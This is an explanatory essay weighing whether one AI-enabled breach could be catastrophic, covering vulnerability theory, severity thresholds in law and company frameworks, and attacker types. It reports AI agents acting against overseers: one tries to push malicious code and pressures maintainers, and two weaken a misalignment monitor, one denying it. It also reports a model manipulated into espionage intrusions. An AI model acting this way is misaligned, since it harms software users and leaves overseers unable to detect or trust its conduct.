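# Whether one AI-enabled security breach could be catastrophic for a society

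## The argument that one breach is enough

An AI-enabled breach is a successful intrusion into a computer system in which an AI system contributed materially, whether a person directed it or it acted without instruction. Breaches without AI have been common for decades, and in most of them one organisation lost some money and data and had a few weeks of disruption. But hospitals, banks, power grids and water supplies also run on software that contains errors, and people have long worried that an intruder who found the right error could hurt a whole country. The security writer Bruce Schneier's book *Click Here to Kill Everybody* (2018) warned, according to Virus Bulletin's *Book review* (2018), that society is sleepwalking into a situation where something could do roughly what the title describes, "whether by accident or design". AI systems that can find and exploit such errors have turned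 this worry into a more definite argument that a single breach could be catastrophic for a society.

### Basic terms

In a hypothetical supermarket, small computers keep the freezers at minus 18 degrees, and a refrigeration contractor can log in to them from home through a web page. Because of a programming mistake, anyone who leaves the username blank gets in without a password. That mistake is a *vulnerability*, or flaw, meaning an error in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the system's owner meant to forbid. Many official definitions are wider. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards agency, collects more than a dozen definitions, and several of them also count weak procedures, which would include a contractor keeping the password on a sticky note.

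A short program that sends the blank username and turns the freezers up to ten degrees is an *exploit*. If it works, the result is a *breach*. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an *attack* as an attempt, so not every attack is a breach. The distinction matters when large numbers appear in the news. In October 2026 the cloud company Cloudflare detected millions of attempts to exploit two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, according to the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That figure counts attacks, and the number of breaches may be far smaller.

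Once the manufacturer learns of the mistake, it can publish a *patch*, a software change that removes the vulnerability. The patch protects only the stores that install it. A flaw that an attacker finds or uses before any fix exists is a *zero-day*. (NIST's glossary instead defines a *zero day attack* as one that exploits a previously unknown flaw.) The *exposure window* is the time when an attacker can get into a machine through a flaw that someone already knows about. For the supermarket, it opens when the first person notices the blank-username trick and closes when the store's own machines run the corrected page, possibly months after the manufacturer released it.

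Unlike the store's payroll computer, the freezer controllers are *operational technology*, meaning computers that control physical equipment. NIST's entry for *operational technology* lists industrial control systems, building management and fire control as examples. Operators often cannot stop the equipment to install a patch on the day it is released. Restoring the software from a backup does not save food that has already thawed.

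### The four steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. Every realistic defence leaves some exploitable flaws.
2. Capable AI attackers will find some of those flaws before defenders close them.
3. A single success can reach systems on which a society depends.
4. Nobody can stop or reverse the harm in time.

One breach can be a catastrophe if all four claims hold, but the conclusion does not follow if any of them fails. If the login page has no flaw, the attacker has nothing to exploit. If it has one, but the manufacturer finds it first and every store installs the patch overnight, the attacker can no longer use it. If the attacker does get in, but the controller runs only that store's freezers, the town can buy frozen food elsewhere. Even an attacker who reaches the same controller in every supermarket in the country achieves little if alarms sound and staff can set the temperature by hand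 within the hour. Serious trouble requires a flaw that was missed, an attacker who exploits it before it is patched, thousands of stores with the same equipment, and no way to save or replace the food before people go short.

People contest each of these claims. On the first, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, no longer expects anyone to patch all the bugs, while Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, takes the opposite view. On the third, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety, 2025) lists among catastrophic risks AI-generated malware that could cripple a nation's financial systems or critical infrastructure. The paper also sets the threshold for "catastrophic" at roughly a tenth of the world's population. Only India and China have that many people, so an attack that crippled Germany would not meet the threshold unless the damage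 spread abroad.

Even when a breach is almost certain, a catastrophe can be very unlikely. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds and *n* the number of independent attempts. The chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. AI makes attempts take less effort, so *n* can be large. Now let *q* be the chance that a given breach becomes catastrophic, meaning that it reaches something vital and nobody can undo the harm in time. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*. With illustrative values of 1% for *p*, 500 for *n* and one in a million for *q*, the chance of at least one breach exceeds 99%, while the chance of at least one catastrophe is about five in a million.

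The same formula also supports the pessimist's case, since with 100 million attempts instead of 500, the chance of catastrophe rises to about 63%. The argument holds even if the typical breach is not dangerous, as long as *q* is above zero and attackers keep trying. After *N* breaches without a catastrophe, a standard rule of thumb puts *q* below 3/*N* with 95% confidence. That limit holds only if future attackers resemble past ones, which AI puts in doubt. Attempts on a shared flaw are also far from independent, since they tend to succeed or fail together.

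A recent British case bears on the disputed part of the argument. In late November 2026, a hack took down online services of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* described the hack as AI-powered. Millions of claimants still could not use many of the systems on the fifth day, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*, and the government had not said who was responsible. A large part of the population relies on the department's systems, and how serious the harm becomes depends on how long the department takes to restore them.

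### What AI can do

As of December 2026, AI can carry out large parts of an intrusion unaided. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated company network in a UK government test, with their safeguards off and no human defenders present. The freezer example is also realistic. After an attack on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets in October 2026, researchers at the security company Claroty used AI to help build working exploits against the same systems in 28 minutes, for about $6 of AI use, according to the Center for AI Safety. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the supermarket attackers used AI. Google's threat researchers found that the monthly rate of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities had doubled during the year, which gives attackers more flaws to exploit and defenders more to fix.

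### Three kinds of attacker

The first kind is criminals or states that use AI as a tool. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it assessed to be Chinese state-sponsored. The group manipulated Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into attempting intrusions against about 30 targets, including banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to the Indian research centre CAPSS (2026). Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The Center for AI Safety cites an October 2026 Reuters report that a criminal had used AI agents to hack into more than 100 companies. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill* (2026), Schneier calls modern AI "a universal adviser to help people do harmful things". It is hard to keep this help from people who would misuse it. Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview because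 it was so good at finding security flaws, but the company Aisle reproduced the published results with smaller, cheaper models, as Schneier notes in *Entries Tagged "patching"*.

AI can make these attackers more skilled and let them carry out more attacks, but it doesn't change their motives. A ransomware gang needs victims who can pay, and a spy wants to stay unnoticed. Neither would gain much from a society's collapse, though either could cause more damage than intended. *Cybersecurity and AI* describes a 2021 ransomware attack that led to the shutdown of a major oil pipeline on the US East Coast for several days, with drivers in several states queuing for petrol.

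AI agents that go beyond their instructions raise a different problem, because it isn't clear that ransom payments or threats of retaliation would influence them. The Center for AI Safety describes two incidents. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to upload malicious code to a real software repository and pressured the human maintainers to accept it. At OpenAI, two agents weakened a system meant to detect misaligned behaviour, and one of them denied doing so. Neither incident came close to a catastrophe for society, since one was an attempted upload and the other took place during internal tasks. But the OpenAI agents interfered with the kind of monitoring needed to catch such behaviour early.

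Some states could do great damage without AI. *Cybersecurity and AI* suggests that infrastructure failures are rare more because potential attackers hold back than because the systems are secure. The evidence for this is thin. The paper infers it from the many known weaknesses and the few failures, but other explanations, such as the difficulty of causing lasting physical damage, would fit the same facts. If the paper is right, AI adds little to what the most capable governments can already do, and the danger would lie in giving the same ability to people with less reason to hold back.

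### Who holds each side

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), come closest to saying that one failure is enough. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about extinction from superintelligence, an AI smarter than humanity collectively. It compares the difficulty of controlling such an AI to the difficulties of space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. According to Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, the lesson they draw from computer security is that a defence must hold against every exotic edge case an intelligent adversary might exploit, and that with a superintelligence the adversary could be the system the guardrails are meant to contain.

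Yudkowsky has made the point about adversaries for years. *AI safety mindset*, an earlier essay, describes security as defence against opponents "who will seek out any flaw", and MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a dialogue in which a security professional tries to persuade a philanthropist that secure software is a subject of its own. The supermarket example shows why it might be. A contractor who logs in every day for ten years may never leave the username blank, so the page works perfectly by the usual standards of reliability, but an attacker will leave it blank on purpose. Passing tests of ordinary use is therefore weak evidence of safety under attack, which supports the first two claims of the argument whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

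Yudkowsky and Soares base their claim that nobody could recover from a breach on the attacker's power. In a passage from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Adler quotes in his review, they write that safeguards must work "on the first try", because a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed. They say they are not worried about existing systems, so the book is poor evidence that a breach by today's criminals or agents would be irreversible. The claim is open to dispute even for far stronger AI. Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power, and that tighter security at laboratories and constant monitoring by cheaper models would be real obstacles. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Adler also quotes, fully expects an AI system to escape from a laboratory at some point, spread across the internet and do significant damage, but he doubts that it could cause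 extinction.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They focus on what happens after an attack begins, and their main answer to AI's dangers is resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the sender plans a sales campaign or a fraud, so they argue that training models to refuse will never be the main defence. The main defences belong downstream, in mail filters, browsers, operating systems and trained staff. For the supermarket, this means having an alarm and a manual thermostat, regardless of what the attacker's AI will write. They also expect AI to help defenders, who can search their own systems for flaws before attackers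 do.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI spreads slowly through the economy, but in a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they say this does not slow attackers, who do not have to wait for organisations to change how they work. They cite the history of internet worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Worms did billions of dollars of damage, and for a time teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites. Rewards for reporting bugs, better operating systems, automated testing and faster patching then brought the problem under control, without restrictions on who could own a computer. This history is good evidence that a society can absorb a new class of attack over some years. It is weaker evidence about a first attack on physical equipment, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves name hospitals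 and power grids among the under-defended systems that AI will put "at real risk".

Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in defenders is also open to challenge. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that scholars have argued for decades over whether cyberspace favours attack or defence, and that they appear to lean towards attack. Schneier is hopeful about AI for defence, but in *Entries Tagged "computer security"* he expects attackers to concentrate on old software whose flaws defenders can find but cannot reliably patch. Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend is already official advice, but it is difficult to carry out. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to make sure they can isolate and recover compromised systems while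 keeping critical services running, and its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, concedes that none of this is new. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming, and they warn that the work will not happen without investment and planning.

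## How severity is measured and where catastrophe begins

Suppose the blank-username trick works on refrigeration controllers throughout a country of 50 million people, including those in food warehouses and hospital pharmacies, and an AI system uses it to raise the temperatures overnight. Forty people die, most because hospitals run out of refrigerated medicines. Businesses and hospitals lose $4 billion. After three days, engineers have every controller working again, fresh stock arrives, and daily life returns to normal.

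Many people would call this a catastrophe, and it might qualify as one under Californian law, but it falls far short of most other published definitions. The thresholds range from just over 50 people killed or seriously injured to a tenth of humanity, and they also differ in which harms they count.

### What each measure captures

Deaths are easy to compare between countries, but someone has to decide which deaths the breach caused. A patient who dies because the pharmacy's insulin spoiled clearly counts, but one who dies two months later, after the hospital postponed an operation, may or may not. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that researchers often neglect second-order effects, meaning harms that follow from the initial harm. Statisticians can look for delayed deaths by comparing the death rate with a normal year's, but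 about 1,400 people already die every day in a country of this size, so a few dozen more would be hard to detect. A death count also misses harm to the living, such as an attack that erases the savings records of ten million people but might kill nobody that week.

Measuring harm in money covers more kinds of it, but the total depends heavily on what the accountant includes. Thawed food is a loss under any method. Some lost sales are only delayed, since many customers who could not shop on Tuesday will shop on Friday. The size of the economy matters too. A loss of $4 billion is 0.2% of a year's output for a country that produces $2 trillion, and 20% for one that produces $20 billion. Poor households can lose everything and barely change the total, because they own little.

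Person-days are the number of people affected multiplied by the number of days the disruption lasts. Thirty million people without running water for three days and one million without it for 90 days both come to 90 million person-days, although many households can store enough water for three days and almost none can for 90. Person-days also don't reflect what people have lost. In the British benefits hack, a claimant waiting to update an address and a claimant waiting for food money each add one person-day for every day they wait.

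The number of sectors hit is a rough guide to whether people can turn to substitutes. The freezer breach hits food and health care. An attack on the power grid hits only one sector at first but would soon stop phones, water pumps and card payments, so a simple count can rank the smaller event higher. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) therefore treats the connections that let a failure cascade as one of four criteria for systemic risk. The others are the scale and scope of the damage, possible irreversibility, and collective harm that exceeds the sum of the individual harms. Collective harm is the hardest to see in a table of losses. For example, an attack that stops one bank's customers from withdrawing money harms each of them individually, but if it leads everyone to doubt every bank, payments can stop even at banks the attacker never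 touched.

Reversibility can mean restoring the service or undoing the harm. If a breach shuts down freezers for three days and 40 patients die as a result, restarting the freezers restores the service but does not undo the deaths. Similarly, a hospital can restore its records system from a backup but cannot retract medical files that a thief has published. In an incident report, "full recovery" usually means that the machines are working again. A completely reversible outage can still be ruinous if reversing it takes a year.

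Severity also depends on whether the institutions that would respond still function, which is the hardest criterion to put a number on. Officials can use proxies, such as how quickly someone answers an emergency call or whether banks settle the day's payments by evening. Good results on an ordinary day are weak evidence about a crisis, because an institution may work well until two others it relies on fail together. In the freezer breach, three days are enough because the hospitals, repair firms and police all keep working.

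### Scales for officials and financial regulators

US agencies have rated cyber incidents since 2016 on a severity schema that runs from level 0 to level 5. A level 3 incident is likely to have a "demonstrable" impact on matters such as public health, national security or the economy, and a level 4 incident is likely to have a "significant" one. Level 5, an emergency, means an imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives. The schema sets no thresholds for deaths or dollar losses, so officials can rate an incident before anyone knows the toll. If the freezer breach happened in the United States, they would have good grounds to rate it level 5 on the first morning, while medicines were warming in hospitals across the country. Level 4 would fit better once engineers had regained control.

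The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. Its founding regulation, which Hacker and colleagues quote, defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in that system with potentially "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy". In a 2020 report on cyber risk, the ESRB explained that other weaknesses or a loss of confidence can amplify the shock from an incident, which becomes a systemic event when the financial system can no longer absorb it. The freezer breach falls far short of this threshold because banks keep making payments and can lend supermarkets enough to get through a bad week. More deaths would not make the breach systemic unless they also damaged the financial system.

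### The thresholds in law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the lowest numerical threshold of those considered here. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, a "catastrophic risk" must be foreseeable and material. The developer's frontier model must stand to play a material part in killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or in causing over $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

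- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Forty deaths alone would not meet the threshold, but eleven serious injuries would bring the total to 51. The $4 billion would easily qualify if it were all property loss. Suppose, though, that spoiled stock and ruined equipment make up $700 million, and the rest is lost sales and overtime. The result then depends on whether lost income counts. The statute defines property as "tangible or intangible" and does not mention income. An earlier draft, which the California State Assembly analysed, referred instead to damage to "rights in money or property", a phrase that fits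 purely financial losses more easily. That draft also set the threshold for people harmed at more than 100.

Who was in charge matters just as much. If a gang chose the targets and approved each step, the freezer breach falls outside the definition, even if it killed 4,000 people. Real cases may be hard to classify. People directed the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, but AI did most of the work, and lawyers could dispute whether such supervision was meaningful. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An attacker who used a smaller model would not trigger it, and Aisle's results suggest that a smaller model can be good enough.

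New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets the same limits, "more than fifty people" or more than $1 billion in property, and the same conditions on what the model did. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the two states share one definition. An earlier Senate version defined "critical harm" as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property".

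These low thresholds are easier to understand given that crossing them leads to a duty to report, and neither definition by itself obliges anyone to withdraw a model. When a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, the developer must report it within 15 days of discovery in California and within 72 hours in New York. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

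### The thresholds companies set for themselves

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs decisions about developing and releasing models, sets a far higher threshold. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the "hundreds of billions of dollars". Economic damage covers more than property, so the whole $4 billion counts. Even so, if "thousands" starts at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, the freezer breach falls short by a factor of 50 on both measures. OpenAI also requires that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable" before it tracks a type of risk most closely. The 40 deaths would meet that requirement but not the severity threshold.

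The framework's cyber levels measure what a model can do, regardless of whether it has caused harm. A model is rated "High" if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. It is rated "Critical" if, equipped with tools, it can develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It is also rated Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

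In September 2026 OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* bases the rating on evaluations of the model's abilities, so it is not evidence that a catastrophe has happened. A breach can also do great harm without a Critical model, since leaving a username blank takes almost no skill. The definitions may change too, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

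Anthropic sets no numerical threshold for catastrophe. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company says it uses the term in its plain meaning and addresses statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate documents. OpenAI also explains its legal compliance separately, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The capability thresholds in Anthropic's February 2026 policy cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, with no separate entry for cyberattacks. Anthropic's revision notes up to May (Anthropic, 2026) mention no change on either point. The freezer breach destabilises one country's food supply for three days, which is well short of destabilising global systems.

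The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets the cyber threshold at a model that helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The threshold includes no figure, so the freezer breach could fall on either side of it. Because the threshold refers to expected harm, a model could also cross it by making moderate attacks much more common.

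### The thresholds researchers use

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a single five-level scale so that experts can rate very different risks. Catastrophic harm on this scale means, for example, more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. "Substantial" harm covers 1 to 99 casualties, and "severe" harm covers financial losses between $100 million and $10 billion. The freezer breach is therefore substantial by its deaths and severe by its financial losses. Chin sets a higher threshold for catastrophe, at several million fatalities or severe disruption of the global social and political order.

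Each rule that has both a human and a financial limit implies an exchange rate between the two. California's is about $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. OpenAI's is about $100 million, if its wording is again read as 2,000 people and $200 billion. The rate on the scale of Saeri and colleagues is $100,000 per death, a thousand times less than OpenAI's. A breach that causes only financial loss can therefore be "catastrophic" on their scale when that loss is equivalent to rather few deaths under the other two rules. Saeri and colleagues warn that their levels may not be equivalent across types of harm, and suggest that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

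| Rule | Where the line lies | The freezer breach |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property, plus conditions on the model's conduct | Depends on injuries, type of loss and human control |
| US severity schema | Level 5: imminent threat to lives, wide-scale services or the government | Level 5 at first, then level 4 |
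| ESRB | The financial system cannot absorb the shock | Not systemic |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | About 50 times too small |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe scale", without a figure | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Existential threats or destabilised global systems | Well below |
| Saeri and colleagues | Over one million deaths or over $100 billion | Below: "substantial" or "severe" |
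| Chin | Several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order | Well below |
| Grey and Segerie | About a tenth of the world's population | Far below |

People who disagree about whether one breach could be catastrophic may expect the same events but define catastrophe differently. The chance *q* that a given breach becomes a catastrophe can't be estimated until a threshold is set. It could be one in a thousand by California's definition and too small to estimate by Chin's.

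### From one organisation to all of humanity

Harm is organisational when it falls mainly on the breached organisation and the people who deal with it. A catastrophe is societal when a large part of a country's population loses something it needs and the country cannot replace it in time. It is global when this happens to many countries at once. The difference matters in practice because neighbours can send medicines, generators and engineers if only one country's controllers fail, but each government will keep its engineers at home if the same controllers fail everywhere. The freezer breach reaches a whole country, but the country repairs it in time, so the harm is societal but not catastrophic.

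The share of a society's people who die or go without necessities is a more informative measure of harm to that society than the absolute number. Iceland has about 400,000 inhabitants, so it could lose all of them without reaching a threshold of one million deaths. But measuring by share makes 50,000 deaths in India look negligible.

Existential harm is permanent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis published in October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three forms: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. An enormous disaster is not existential if people survive, keep or rebuild enough of civilisation, and can still direct it. People could also lose influence permanently without a disaster, by gradually handing over decisions until they had no realistic way to take them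 back.

Severe disruption leads to such an outcome only if several further things go wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an illustrative sequence in which a hazardous process has real-world effects, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and preservation or recovery also fails. Each step needs its own evidence. In the freezer breach, the temperatures actually rise and the effects spread through the country, but the engineers succeed on the third day and the sequence stops. Even a far worse event would meet obstacles, since people live in widely separated places under different conditions, and some could adapt.

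These obstacles are weaker when many places depend on the same systems. The two authors note that shared models and infrastructure could make failures correlated, and a controller sold in 60 countries could bring the same flaw to all of them before anyone noticed. Their analysis is conceptual, and they decline to estimate a probability of extinction. It shows how much someone predicting a global catastrophe has to demonstrate, but it does not measure how often a local failure would spread.

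### Expected loss and worst-case loss

Two people who agree on the threshold can still rank risks differently if one uses expected loss (probability multiplied by cost) and the other uses worst-case loss. Suppose that each year ransomware has a 50% chance of costing a country $2 billion, and a flaw shared by all its power companies has a one-in-1,000 chance of costing $500 billion. Ransomware has the higher expected loss, at $1 billion a year compared with $500 million, but the shared flaw's worst-case loss is 250 times as large. Only the shared flaw could cross OpenAI's financial threshold.

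Ranking by expected loss is the standard approach. Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises setting priorities by impact weighted by likelihood. This works well for frequent losses, because records can be used to estimate their probability. There may be no records for the shared flaw, so the ranking is fragile. If the true chance is one in 400 instead of one in 1,000, the flaw's expected loss rises to $1.25 billion and overtakes that of ransomware.

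Worst-case loss doesn't require a probability, but it has no natural limit, since someone can always imagine a longer outage in a colder winter. Planners often compromise by using the loss they should expect to exceed in only one year out of 100. That fails badly in this example because the shared flaw causes trouble less than once in 100 years, so it drops out of the calculation and the planner prepares for $2 billion. Average severity ratings can also hide differences in the chance of catastrophe. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers tied at a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, but the experts put the probability of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition.

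There is also a practical reason to give large losses more weight than their expected cost. Fifty breaches of $2 billion each, spread over 50 years, cost as much as one breach of $100 billion. But a society can handle the smaller breaches one at a time with the same repair crews, spare parts and emergency funds, while the large breach requires all of them in the same week.

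## How many flaws remain after a thorough search

If a researcher finds the blank-username mistake before any criminal does, and the manufacturer patches it in every store, how much safer the supermarkets become depends on how many other flaws the software has. Fixing one of three flaws removes a third of attackers' options, while fixing one of three thousand removes almost none.

### Sparse or dense

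Vulnerabilities are *sparse* if a program has so few that removing one makes a noticeable difference, and *dense* if there is always another to find. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) reports that the security writer Dan Geer thought them scarce enough for a single buyer to corner the world market, while Schneier called them plentiful but unevenly distributed.

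Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, worked out what the answer means for someone who has just found a flaw. Reporting the flaw leads to a patch, which shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can then attack everyone who has not installed the patch. Suppose this wave of public attacks would cost the supermarkets $8 million. If the researcher keeps quiet, nobody loses anything unless a criminal finds the flaw. If one does, secret attacks cost $2 million before somebody notices, and the public wave follows anyway, for a total of $10 million. If *p* is the chance that a criminal would find the same flaw, keeping quiet has an expected cost of *p* × $10 million, so reporting is cheaper only if *p* is above 80%.

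If flaws are dense, *p* is close to zero for any one flaw, and by this reasoning fixing flaws one at a time can do more harm than good. If they are sparse, a criminal who keeps looking will probably find the same one. The threshold also depends on how fast people patch. If the public wave cost only $1 million, reporting would be worthwhile at any *p* above a third.

To estimate *p*, Rescorla checked whether the supply of undiscovered flaws was running down, using 1,391 flaws from a public database as of May 2003. The rate of discovery showed no clear decline over the years in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0. When Rescorla grouped the flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, the rate clearly declined only for the 1999 group. The data therefore could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which a very large supply would produce. But the rate also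 depends on how many people are looking, so a growing number of searchers could have kept it steady while the supply shrank.

### Better searching helps attackers first

AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models what happens when both search more. An attacker can use a zero-day only if the defender has not also found it. At low levels of search, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. Once both search a lot, the defender has already found most of what the attacker finds. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and the attacker puts in enough effort to find *A* of them and the defender enough to find *D*. As long as neither *A* nor *D* exceeds *N*, the attacker expects to hold *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* flaws that the defender missed.

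As a simplification, suppose the freezer software has 100 flaws and each side finds each flaw with probability *x*, independently of the other side. The chance that the attacker finds a given flaw and the defender misses it is *x*(1 − *x*), so on average the attacker has 100*x*(1 − *x*) usable flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws the attacker expects to hold | Chance of holding at least one |
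|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

The attacker does best when both sides find half the flaws. Further searching by both sides helps the defender, but the defender is as exposed when both have found 99% of the flaws as when both had found 1%. Both sides must find 99.99% to bring the attacker's chance of holding a flaw the defender missed below 1%. The risk is greater in larger programs. If the software had 1,000 flaws and both sides found 99% of them, the attacker would expect to hold about ten that the defender missed, and would almost certainly hold at least one.

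A thorough search leaves an attacker fewer flaws to choose from. An attacker with 25 flaws can pick the one that gives access to the temperature controls, but if a single flaw remains, it may only freeze the display.

### When both sides find the same flaws

The table assumes that the two searches are independent, but attackers and defenders who use the same AI model will tend to find, and miss, the same flaws. Suppose the attacker's search gives the same result as the defender's for 90% of the flaws and is independent for the rest. After a 99% search, the attacker's chance of holding a usable flaw falls from 63% to about 9%. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that highly optimised tools might well have this effect, and that it would favour defenders. It favours them only if they search first and users install the patches.

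Two days before the 2026 hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that researchers had found with an OpenAI model, and teams then withdrew five of the six entries against Firefox (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If the patch was the reason, five teams had been relying on the same flaw.

Attackers can also avoid the overlap on purpose. An older technique called *fuzzing* feeds a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs until something crashes. Public reports show which parts of open-source projects the fuzzers have not reached, and Chauvin points out in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that attackers already look there. Different tools may also overlap less than the model suggests. Vlcek reports in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that analysis engines produce lists of flaws that barely overlap, even on identical code. Vlcek writes for Aisle, which sells such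 an engine and benefits if customers believe that a general-purpose model is not enough.

### The cost of the next flaw

Fuzzing also provides the best measurements of how quickly the returns from a search diminish. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs and used the timings to calculate what more machines would have found. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same flaws in half the time. But finding each additional flaw in the same time multiplies the number of machines needed. If one more flaw requires twice as many machines, ten more require about a thousand times as many.

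Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding flaws by fuzzing on 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million machines for a month, and finds and fixes five critical flaws. An attacker with the same fuzzer and 5 million machines would then have at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical flaw within a month. The attacker would need at least 250 million machines to find five more.

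This helps a defender who searches first, since everyone who searches later needs far more computing power to find each new flaw. But the defender never finishes either, because there may always be another flaw that takes even more computing power to find. The result is also limited to one tool used on unchanged code. A better tool may quickly find flaws that the old one would have needed millions of machines to find, and a new AI model is more like a better tool than extra machines.

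### Why nobody can list every flaw

Spring's argument that there will always be more flaws relies on Alan Turing's proof that no method can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. A method that could label every state of any program as secure or insecure would have to determine whether the list of states ever ends, which is the same as determining whether the program stops. So no method can label all the states of every program.

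Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to a machine with no connection to people or networks. Spring answers that checking every state would still be infeasible. A program that uses 3.5 gigabytes of memory has more than 10^8,000,000,000 possible states, and cryptographers already rely on attackers being unable to search through 10^77.

The argument is strong against claims that a tool can certify all software, but it is weaker evidence that a particular program has flaws. A program that only prints the date may have none, and engineers can prove important properties of some larger programs. The theorem also doesn't establish how hard the remaining flaws are to find. Spring leaves open whether defenders could make finding the next flaw cost an attacker more than it is worth. If they could, software with many flaws might still be safe in practice.

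### Firefox

In 2026, AI scans of two heavily studied programs gave the theorists data to check their ideas against. Anthropic says its researchers used the model Claude Opus 4.6 early in the year to scan nearly 6,000 files of Firefox code and sent Mozilla 112 reports. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the collaboration led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148.

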